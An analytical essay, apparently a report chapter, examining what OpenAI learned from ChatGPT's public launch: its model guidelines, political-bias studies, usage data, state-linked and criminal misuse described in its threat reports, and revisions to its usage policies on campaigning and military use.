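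OpenAI published part of the guidelines with its post. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue* describes a three-page document dated July 2022, four months before the launch. On controversial topics, ChatGPT was supposed to offer to describe the views of different people and movements, and to break loaded questions into simpler factual ones. It was not supposed to take sides or judge one group as good or bad. If a user asked for an argument in favour of something, it should generally write one, unless the position was inflammatory or dangerous. In an example from the guidelines quoted by The Verge, ChatGPT should argue for using more fossil fuels "without qualifiers" if a user asks it to.

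That was one of the requests ChatGPT had refused. If the example was in the guidelines from the start, users had shown OpenAI that its training had failed to make ChatGPT follow the rule. But OpenAI may have added the example later. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that the company updated the guidelines in December, shortly after the launch, based on what it had learned from the launch. In that case, the complaint may have changed the rule within weeks. Nothing OpenAI published at the time settles which happened. The blog post *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave* (2023) complained that July 2022 was a lifetime ago in the technology's development and asked OpenAI to show the most up-to-date version of the guidelines.

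OpenAI promised to give reviewers clearer instructions about pitfalls tied to bias and about controversial figures and themes, and said this was based on what it had learned since the launch. It also planned to publish aggregated demographic information about the reviewers, which was another possible source of bias, and to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour. It warned that customisation, taken to an extreme, could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

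OpenAI took another fifteen months to publish a fuller set of rules. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented a first draft of a document on how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* later reported that the company had held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. It could have held such sessions in 2022, with only the participants using the model.

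### How far did ChatGPT lean?

The complaints relied on single answers that people had chosen because they were striking. Researchers soon tested ChatGPT more systematically. In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave it the questionnaires of two voting advice websites, which tell voters which party agrees with them most. For Germany they used 38 statements, including one that air traffic should be taxed more, and made ChatGPT choose between agree, disagree and neutral. Its answers had an alignment score of 72.4% with the Greens, 67.1% with the Socialists, 55.3% with the Conservatives and 38.2% with the Nationalists. On 30 Dutch statements, its answers again aligned most with the Greens, at 47%. In 2021 the Greens had won 14.8% of the vote in Germany and 5.2% in the Netherlands.

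Hartmann and colleagues also used the Political Compass, an online test with 62 propositions that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. ChatGPT came out as left-libertarian. The paper's figure of 630 statements seems to count repeats. The three questionnaires contain 130 different statements, and the total comes to 630 if the researchers entered each German and Compass statement six times, once in the main test and five times in checks that changed the order, the language or the wording. The Greens came first or joint first in all six German runs. In the remaining check, the researchers entered the same prompts again, and the Greens' score fell to 65.8% while the Nationalists' rose to 44.7%, so any single score was partly due to chance.

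In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions 100 times, in a new random order each time, to account for chance. They found a systematic lean towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. They did the research in spring 2023, according to the University of East Anglia. That was too soon after OpenAI promised clearer instructions to show whether the instructions worked.

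A serious objection to these studies is that hardly anyone uses a chatbot in this way. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed twelve works that had given language models the Political Compass, ten of which pushed the model to pick one of the test's four answers. They then put the test's 62 propositions to ten models without that pressure. Three of the four OpenAI models never gave a usable answer, and the fourth gave only one. Of 100 sampled unusable answers from all ten models, 95% stressed that the model could not have an opinion and 63% set out arguments for both sides. If a model takes a side only when a researcher forces it to, its answer is weak evidence of what it would tell anyone else.

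GPT-3.5's political scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Röttger and colleagues asked how it "perceives" each proposition, it scored -1.5 on the economic axis and -1.9 on the social one, where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored -3.2 and -4.4. Those two results are further apart than the test placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When they asked for free text, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format. About two thirds of the changes on economic questions were towards the right.

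This criticism casts more doubt on the exact scores than on the direction of the lean. GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice test, and Hartmann and colleagues had found much the same with a different version a year earlier. It seems safe to say that early ChatGPT leaned left on questionnaires. Questionnaires don't measure how often the lean showed in ordinary conversation, and Hartmann and colleagues wrote that restricted access to OpenAI's data limited anyone's ability to study that.

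OpenAI has that data, and in October 2025 it published an estimate. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. Another model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
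- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI scored political bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Emotionally charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than emotionally charged conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias.

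The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI itself attributes the low rate partly to this. A rate for political conversations alone would be more informative. OpenAI also wrote the definition and the questions, and supplied the model that did the grading. Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that a closer reading of the paper reveals something other than the objectivity OpenAI claims to seek. His headline fits at least one of the five faults, amplifying the user's view, which has more to do with flattery than with political leaning.

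Outside researchers have kept finding a political lean. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put political statements in ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers shifted with the user politics it could infer. Without such information, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

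Methods have also moved closer to real use. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare the votes a model predicts with real votes in parliament. In the test used in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user reveals their views on climate change over several messages, asks whether humans are causing it, and then presses twice for a straight answer. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a way to sort users' political messages by topic, purpose and ideology. Researchers still have no agreed score for political bias, and may never have one. The subtitle of *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) calls political bias in these models "instrument-dependent", meaning the result varies with the test.

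These tests could have been done without a hundred million users. One invited tester could have typed 130 statements into ChatGPT before the launch and found the same political lean that Hartmann and colleagues found. But a questionnaire would not have shown how angry people would get about it, which Schulman said he had underestimated.

### What most people were doing

Jailbreaks and political provocations are a poor guide to ordinary use. The fullest account of ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming that came out almost three years after the launch. It covers the consumer product from November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the analysis drew on 1.5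 million conversations, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

To protect privacy, Chatterji and colleagues had an automated system classify a representative sample of conversations. The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) notes that many of the authors had privileged access to the data because they work for OpenAI, and praises their detailed explanation of the privacy precautions. Outsiders lack that access, which makes it hard for them to check the results.

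Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. National Review reports that writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that about two thirds of all writing requests were for changes to the user's own text, such as editing or translation. It also reports that requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10% of all messages and computer programming only 4.2%. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew faster than work messages.

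Much of this is market research. Knowing that people want help with editing more often than with programming is useful to OpenAI, but it doesn't make anyone safer. Public release was also most clearly necessary for this kind of knowledge, because a representative sample of users has to be drawn from the general public.

Some of the findings bear on safety. People who ask for guidance or information often can't judge the answer themselves, so an invented fact is more dangerous to them than to someone who has ChatGPT edit their own letter and can compare the two versions. Pupils who use it as a tutor are also badly placed to notice its mistakes. Self-expression, which includes personal and emotional talk, was a relatively small share of use, but with 700 million people using ChatGPT each week, it still amounts to a great deal of text.

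The study also found that early users were disproportionately male, a gap that later narrowed sharply. OpenAI's lessons from the first months therefore came from users who did not represent the people who would later rely on ChatGPT. Problems that mainly affect underrepresented groups could have stayed rare in those months, even with tens of millions of users.

The share of conversations with each purpose also shows very little about misuse. A job application and a fraudulent email both count as writing, and a few hundred people trying to do harm would barely change percentages calculated from 1.5 million conversations. To find these people, OpenAI had to look at what particular accounts were doing.

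## What misuse did OpenAI find among its users?

OpenAI found government hackers, propagandists and fraudsters among ChatGPT's users. Most of them used it for fairly ordinary work, such as translating messages, polishing reports and fixing code. The company began publishing threat reports about them in February 2024, more than fourteen months after the launch. The reports describe particular operations in detail but give very little idea of how common misuse is.

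### How OpenAI detects misuse

The first checks are automated. The moderation classifier may flag a message, or ChatGPT may refuse it, but neither helps much when the request looks harmless. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. For example, a romance scammer and a person in love might both ask ChatGPT to translate a love letter.

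OpenAI's staff also investigate suspicious accounts. They use the company's models to pursue leads and work out what an adversary intends, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). An investigator who reads a whole series of conversations may see a purpose that isn't clear from any single message, but may still have to guess. In one case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), users who were probably in China drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI thought the emails resembled a foreign intelligence service's approach. But some of the requests could have passed for ordinary recruitment, and the company could not tell whether anyone had sent them.

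OpenAI says it focuses on patterns of behaviour because single requests reveal so little. In one group of Korean-language accounts that it banned, each account seemed to have its own narrow task, and many were active only in short periods. The group's activity also overlapped with a hacking campaign described by the security company Trellix. In another case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. This method is good at finding teams, but less suited to finding a careful person with one account, who leaves much less of a pattern.

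Other companies give OpenAI tips about misuse, though these only help when another company has already noticed something. Microsoft shared information for the first threat report, and a lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate a user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles about African politics.

OpenAI then bans the accounts, though the people behind them can open new ones or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, has the same title as the October one and describes a campaign connected to a Philippine marketing firm. OpenAI believed the campaign's operators had tried several times to return after the ban.

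OpenAI may also ban the wrong people. In November 2026, paying users complained of being banned without warning, according to a Russian news report, *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026). One said OpenAI rejected an appeal after about a minute. These complaints are unconfirmed, and OpenAI has not said how many of the bans were mistakes.

### What the threat reports cover

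OpenAI's first report, in February 2024, described five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. They mostly used OpenAI's services to look up public information, translate, and get help with simple code. In May, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered propaganda, and *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) followed in October, in a year with many elections. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) also described what appeared to be a surveillance operation from China.

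The reports of June 2025, October 2025 and February 2026 each cover several kinds of misuse. Sorting their 24 case studies by main purpose gives these numbers:

| Kind of misuse | June 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Cyber activity | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Scams | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The "other" cases are fraudulent applications for remote IT jobs, surveillance proposals from accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, and the invitations to American officials. A case study can cover more than one network, as the October chapter on scams does, so the table doesn't count networks.

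In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It published at least twelve more cases over the following year: seven in the February 2026 report, two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August), and two in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October). The total should be above 50, unless some networks appear twice. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* puts the number of influence operations at 30, which would be roughly half of the total, as in the table.

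Propaganda may not make up half of all misuse, because it is easier to trace than fraud. Propagandists have to publish what they write, so an investigator can search social media for the words of a comment that ChatGPT generated. Fraudsters work mostly in private messages, which OpenAI can see only if the fraudsters paste them into ChatGPT.

### How much the models helped

OpenAI's judgement has changed little since 2024, when it said its models gave hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities". In October 2025, it said its models had consistently refused outright malicious requests, and it found no evidence that they had given anyone new tactics or novel offensive capabilities. A year later, it said AI had helped the Russian and Iranian groups write more efficiently and fluently, but that their methods largely resembled those used before generative AI, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI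 disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

The best evidence for this view is a set of seven tweets that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote them all from the same prompt, the difference in views probably had more to do with the accounts than with the writing.

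In some operations, ChatGPT did only a small part of the work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI sampled 36 articles from one operation's website and that the operators had copied 34 of them from real academics. They used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site and to remove wording that might identify them as Russian speakers.

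But a tool can be very useful to a criminal without giving them a new capability. In a scam that OpenAI described in February 2026, people who were probably in Cambodia posed as American lawyers and offered to recover money that victims had lost to earlier scams. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. Translation isn't new, but someone who can't write convincing English may be unable to run this scam without it. OpenAI's comparison with publicly available tools shows whether ChatGPT made a new kind of crime possible, but not how much more of an existing crime people could commit with it. The finding about hackers is also limited to the models of 2025, and stronger models could give hackers more help.

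### What came of the attempts

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign seemed to have gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI then found memes and a hashtag online that matched the report. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the campaign's most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's social media accounts within days.

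The refusal denied the user some help but didn't stop the campaign. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user came back for help with editing. The user's other documents referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on the operation's own machines, where OpenAI can't monitor or ban anyone.

OpenAI used the name "Date Bait" for a fraud that targeted young men in Indonesia and very likely operated from Cambodia. Social media adverts led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist for a fake dating agency. Staff then took over and pressed them to pay for a series of invented tasks. The fraudsters' inputs to ChatGPT suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure. Some workers were easy to identify because, for example,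 they had given their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

The operation with the widest reach appeared in the October 2026 report. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, people in Russia ran a fake research centre whose Latin American employees seemed to believe it was real. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), one success the operators claimed was posing as a regional education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian newspaper did report one such event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament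 then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

OpenAI gave the operation 5 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads. This was the highest rating it had given any operation. Anyone can check that the school event and the politician's comment happened, but much of the evidence that the Russians caused them comes from the group's internal reports. CNA notes that the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. The rating may be right, but it relies partly on reports by people who exaggerated their results to their bosses.

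### Which kinds of misuse OpenAI had predicted

OpenAI had forecast much of this. In January 2023, its researchers published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* with colleagues from Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The project had included a workshop in October 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, attract new groups to it and help firms that produce it for hire. They thought propagandists would write better in languages they knew poorly and be harder to detect because they would no longer need to paste the same text everywhere. They also raised the possibility of propaganda through chatbots that reply in real time.

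In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card describing GPT-4's risks and safety tests. The card said that GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing messages if given background information about the target, but was no better than existing tools at finding new weaknesses in software. It also warned that people could use the model to produce propaganda or get help making weapons.

Several of these predictions came true. OpenAI found propaganda for hire in the Philippines and Pakistan, and thought the Iranian operation of 2026 looked commercial too. Many of the cases involved better writing in foreign languages. The forecast about hacking was also accurate, at least for the models of 2024 and 2025. After more than a year of public use, OpenAI said in its first threat report that the five hacking groups' activities were consistent with what a small group of invited experts had found earlier when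 they red-teamed GPT-4.

Persuasion on a large scale has so far been much rarer than people feared. The Philippine campaign posted thousands of comments, but none of those that OpenAI found online had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. Campaigns did better when they got stories into established news outlets. The Iranian group published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, while its social media comments attracted little attention. A chatbot that replied to people in real time did appear, but it was used in a romance scam, where it played a flirtatious receptionist.

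None of the 24 case studies in the table concerns chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because OpenAI might deal with it without publishing a case study.

Neither forecast seems to have included propagandists using a chatbot for their own paperwork. In June 2025, OpenAI described an operation, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write a performance review of its own campaign, with timelines and the steps for maintaining fake accounts. The Russian group of 2026 used ChatGPT mostly for reports to superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators were trying to save themselves work and that this helped get them caught. The researchers of 2023 had worried that language models would make propaganda harder to detect. They may have been right about the posts, but operators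 who used ChatGPT also revealed their plans to OpenAI, because the chatbot ran on the company's servers.

These forecasts look rather more accurate than OpenAI's early expectations for GPT-3, which underestimated spam. This may be partly because the threat reports cover organised networks, which the experts had also been thinking about, and leave out most petty misuse.

### How outside data compares

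For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 media-reported cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, covering tools from many companies. They recorded each offender's methods and apparent goal where they could. The researchers worked at Google's DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org, so they were independent of OpenAI but not of the AI industry.

The most common goal was to influence opinion, at 27%, followed by making money from products such as mass-produced books (21%), scams and fraud (18%), and harassment (about 6%). Cyberattacks made up 1.2%. The paper describes the largest of these figures as shares of reported cases, but the percentages in its table are shares of 249 pairings of a method with a goal, so a case with several methods counts more than once.

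Like OpenAI, Marchal and colleagues found that influencing opinion was the largest category of misuse and that most people used easily accessible features requiring little technical skill. Nearly nine in ten cases involved using a system's abilities. The rest were attacks on the system itself, mostly by researchers, with only two found outside research. They warned that jailbreaks probably happen without attracting press coverage, as they certainly do with ChatGPT.

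Hacking accounts for 5 of OpenAI's 24 case studies but almost none of the media cases. A journalist can hear a fake recording of a politician, but has no way of knowing that a hacker asked a chatbot to fix some code. OpenAI can see that request, but often can't see what the hacker did with the code.

Marchal and colleagues found sexual images of high school students that bullies had made with AI, and similar images of journalists and celebrities. None of OpenAI's 24 case studies is about this kind of private harassment, although the Chinese operation did harass dissidents. Some of the difference comes from the tools. ChatGPT produced only text when it launched, but text accounted for only 78 of the 258 matches Marchal and colleagues made between methods and types of media. The rest were images, audio or video.

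OpenAI's newer cases are closer to the media data in this respect. By February 2026, the company was finding that scammers had used its tools to make fake lawyers' membership cards and a picture of a fictitious receptionist. One Rybar user also made promotional videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. A study of ChatGPT in its first year would have missed most of this, however many people used it.

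### What the numbers leave out

Many of the cases are credible because outsiders can check parts of them. The FBI publicly warned about the fake lawyers, and security companies had already described some of the hacking groups. A 2023 Voice of America report matched the Chinese user's description of a campaign of fake obituaries for a living dissident. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how these cases compare with the ones it missed or chose not to publish.

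OpenAI has published nothing that would show what share of the networks it catches. If it had caught 40, for example, it would have missed another 40 if it catches half of them, or about 4,000 if it catches one in a hundred. In October 2026 it didn't even disclose how many accounts it had banned. A rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. They probably make offenders look more careless than they are, because operators who describe their crimes to ChatGPT are easier to catch than those who ask it for one harmless translation at a time. OpenAI judges that its models help offenders only a little, but this may be an underestimate, since people who use a tool badly are likely to get less out of it.

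In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. This is one of the few rates it has published, and it gave no count for either use. The estimate depends on how much fraud OpenAI detected, and fraud is harder to detect because fraudsters have reason to hide what they are doing, while people checking a suspicious message say so openly. If OpenAI had noticed only half of the fraudulent use, the true ratio would be at most one and a half to one.

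The cases OpenAI chooses to report can also suit its interests. The June 2026 report described accounts, probably from China, that had generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate that complaint with foreign propaganda. The operation may well have been real, and OpenAI called the underlying debate legitimate, but it would be useful to know what other cases the company had that month.

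Specific safety improvements are also hard to trace to particular cases. OpenAI says its safety teams use what they learn from banned networks to improve detection, model policies and model behaviour. That is plausible, but the company gives no example of finding a network, changing a safeguard and then measuring less misuse.

### Where offenders would have turned up anyway

Invited red-team testers can show what a model would do for a criminal, as GPT-4's testers did, but they can't show which criminals will use it or what they will ask for. OpenAI needed a service open to the public to learn that.

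Any service with open sign-up would probably have attracted some of the same groups, even if it charged money or wasn't a chatbot. The romance scammers included a paying API customer, and OpenAI had caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 through the API before ChatGPT existed. Blocking whole countries didn't keep offenders out, since people in Russia reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

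OpenAI would probably have seen less of this paperwork if it had offered only the API, because an official who wants a status report edited, or a scam worker with a tax question, is unlikely to write a program to get a model's help. OpenAI saw these requests because ChatGPT was easy enough to use for everyday chores. That required a simple product and open sign-up, but nothing in the threat reports shows that it required hundreds of millions of users.

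## Did use of ChatGPT change the usage policies?

OpenAI's usage policies are its published rules on what people may not do with its systems. They have changed a good deal since ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI has published little evidence that people's use of ChatGPT was the reason. The revision with the best-documented link to misuse came in November 2021, a year before the launch. Most later revisions seem to have had more to do with clearer wording, new customers or competition.

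### Fourteen revisions

The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists fourteen revisions. OpenAI made nine between February 2021 and 9 November 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and five between February 2023 and October 2026. Only one was in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. On average, OpenAI revised its rules every two or three months before the launch and about every nine months after it.

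The number of revisions is a poor measure of how much public use taught OpenAI about misuse, partly because revisions vary so much in size. The changelog entry for 12 March 2021, which includes "small copy and ordering edits", counts as one revision, and so does the entry for January 2024, which covers a rewrite of the whole page that dropped a ban on military use. The early rules also served as instructions for developers who needed OpenAI's approval, so the company had to edit them whenever it changed the procedure. And a general ban on fraud covers new kinds of fraud without another edit.

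### The end of app review

Until late 2022, developers who wanted to offer an app built on OpenAI's models had to submit it and wait for approval. On 25 October, OpenAI began letting developers release apps that complied with its policies without waiting. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT went online, it stopped requiring developers to register their apps at all. From then on, it relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

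OpenAI gave its reasons for ending app review in March 2023, when it let developers build on the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* credited better automated monitoring and listed the end of review among the changes the company had made after six months of feedback from API customers. A spokesperson also said that reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", according to TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*. The article also pointed to a commercial motive, since OpenAI was under pressure to turn a profit and an automated system could take on more developers. The article presented the change as new, but the changelog dates it to the previous autumn.

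This was a lesson from limited access. OpenAI had reviewed apps since 2020 and found that it rarely rejected one. The reviews may still have had an effect, because developers who knew that OpenAI would read their application had good reason not to propose a spam generator, and some may have changed a product to get it approved. Monitoring shows what an app does, not just what its developer promised, but it works only once the app has users, who may already have been harmed.

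ChatGPT's users can't have caused OpenAI's move from checking apps beforehand to monitoring them afterwards, because OpenAI made that change before the public started using ChatGPT.

### The rules of 2023

On 15 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI merged its rules about apps and its rules about content into one set for all users. A copy of that text, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), lists fourteen kinds of disallowed use. Some were familiar, such as malware and hateful content. Others concerned fields where a wrong answer can be harmful. Users could not offer tailored financial advice unless a qualified person had reviewed it, and a similar rule applied to legal advice. They also could not use the models to tell people whether they had a health condition or how to cure one. The list also included political campaigning, lobbying and high-risk government decisions.

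OpenAI also required developers of consumer apps in medicine, finance and law to tell users that they were using AI and to warn them of its limits. Developers had to disclose that a chatbot was an automated system. If a product imitated a living person, it needed that person's consent or a label such as "parody".

Semafor reported in May 2023 that OpenAI had last updated its policies in March and that they now banned, among other things, payday lending and unproven dietary supplements. Neither appears in the copy dated 15 February, which has only broad headings such as "activity that has high risk of economic harm". OpenAI may have added the examples in March without recording the edit, in which case the changelog omits at least one substantive change. The February copy may also be incomplete.

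These bans are hard to connect with anything ChatGPT's users had done. OpenAI did say in the February text that its policies might change as it learned more about "use and abuse of our models". But its changelog entry describes the new detail as guidance for industries "we've considered high risk", which suggests that it had identified those industries earlier. OpenAI attributed the simpler wording to feedback from API customers.

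ChatGPT may have had more to do with the merger of the two sets of rules, possibly because it brought in a new kind of user rather than a new kind of misuse. When most people used OpenAI's models through someone else's app, the company could keep one document for the apps and another for the text. But millions of people were now using ChatGPT directly, and rules written for developers seeking approval were of little use to them.

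The launch changed the rules for ChatGPT's own behaviour more quickly. Kopytoff reported that OpenAI updated them within weeks. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes acceptable use policies, which bind the user, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model will do. A jailbreak exposes a fault in the model's behaviour. The user has usually broken an existing rule, so the developer has to retrain the model but doesn't need to rewrite the policy.

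### Political campaigning

OpenAI had prohibited political content since its content guidelines of November 2021, so it knew campaigning was risky before it released ChatGPT. It still had to work out how to enforce the ban and which kinds of political work to exclude.

By the spring of 2023, the usage policies were more specific. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, they banned producing campaign material in high volumes, targeting it at particular demographic groups, and building chatbots or other products for campaigning or lobbying. They made an exception for grassroots advocacy.

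FiscalNote, which sells data and software to lobbyists in Washington, was the first company known to have come into conflict with this rule. In April 2023 it announced that VoterVoice, its service for organising campaigns aimed at lawmakers, would use ChatGPT to suggest better email subject lines. VoterVoice had sent more than 371 million messages to elected officials the year before. In its press release, FiscalNote said the tool would raise productivity in the "multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". After OpenAI objected, FiscalNote removed that line. The amended release (FiscalNote, 2023) has an editor's note that limits the tool to grassroots campaigns and rules out using it for messages to officials. FiscalNote told Semafor that it had never meant to break the rules.

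OpenAI seems to have acted on a press release, which it could have read without monitoring anyone's use of its models. FiscalNote was also easy to deal with, because it had a reputation to protect and OpenAI had recently chosen it as a "trusted partner". Someone running a campaign from a private ChatGPT account would not have announced it. OpenAI told Semafor that, for such cases, it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign or lobbying text.

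In August 2023 the *Washington Post* tested the rule on ChatGPT. According to Engadget, its prompts included requests for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump and a case to persuade a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Biden. ChatGPT wrote both immediately. Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the *Post* that the company did not want its safeguards to mistakenly block harmless material, such as disease prevention campaigns or small firms' advertising.

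The test showed that OpenAI had not trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. It was weaker evidence that OpenAI never enforced the rule, since a classifier built to detect large volumes of messages would not flag a reporter who asked for two. Still, both prompts asked for a message aimed at a demographic group, which the rule forbade at least for campaign use, and OpenAI could easily have tested them before publishing the rule.

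In January 2024 OpenAI cut off a chatbot that supported Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. Yen (2024), in *OpenAI Shuts Down ChatGPT Use in Bot Supporting Dean Phillips*, called it the company's first move against the use of its technology in political campaigns. But enforcement against ordinary accounts remained weak. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made personalised campaign adverts with a standard paid ChatGPT account in about five minutes.

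Mozilla also quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and that "until we know more" it would not allow applications for campaigning or lobbying. So the ban was a precaution. Public use might have supplied some of the missing knowledge, but an experiment can measure persuasion more directly. Semafor cites one in which Cornell researchers sent state legislators more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators were only slightly less likely to answer the emails written by AI.

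The current rule depends mostly on scale. According to OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, posts or robocalls at scale, or to decide which voter should get which message, even if a human checks each one. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, but it doesn't cite anything it has learned about persuasion since 2023.

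This version permits a lot of harmless office work but remains hard to enforce, because the same paragraph can appear in a speech or a mass email, and OpenAI often can't see what a user does with the text.

### Military use and custom GPTs

Until 10 January 2024, the usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that the rewritten page kept a ban on developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. In its changelog, OpenAI says only that it made the policies clearer and added guidance for particular services.

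OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later added that it wanted to pursue some national security uses, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide clarity and "the ability to have these discussions". This is one of the few revisions for which OpenAI has named an intended customer.

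Critics thought the new wording was too permissive. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said it might allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf said the new policy emphasised legality over safety, and she expected that if armed forces relied on language models, the models' errors would increase civilian casualties. It is unclear how much protection the old clause had offered, because OpenAI had declined the year before to say whether it would enforce it.

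The Intercept also found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested American military personnel were already using it for paperwork. If OpenAI had noticed them too, it had learned from public use that a prohibited customer wanted its product.

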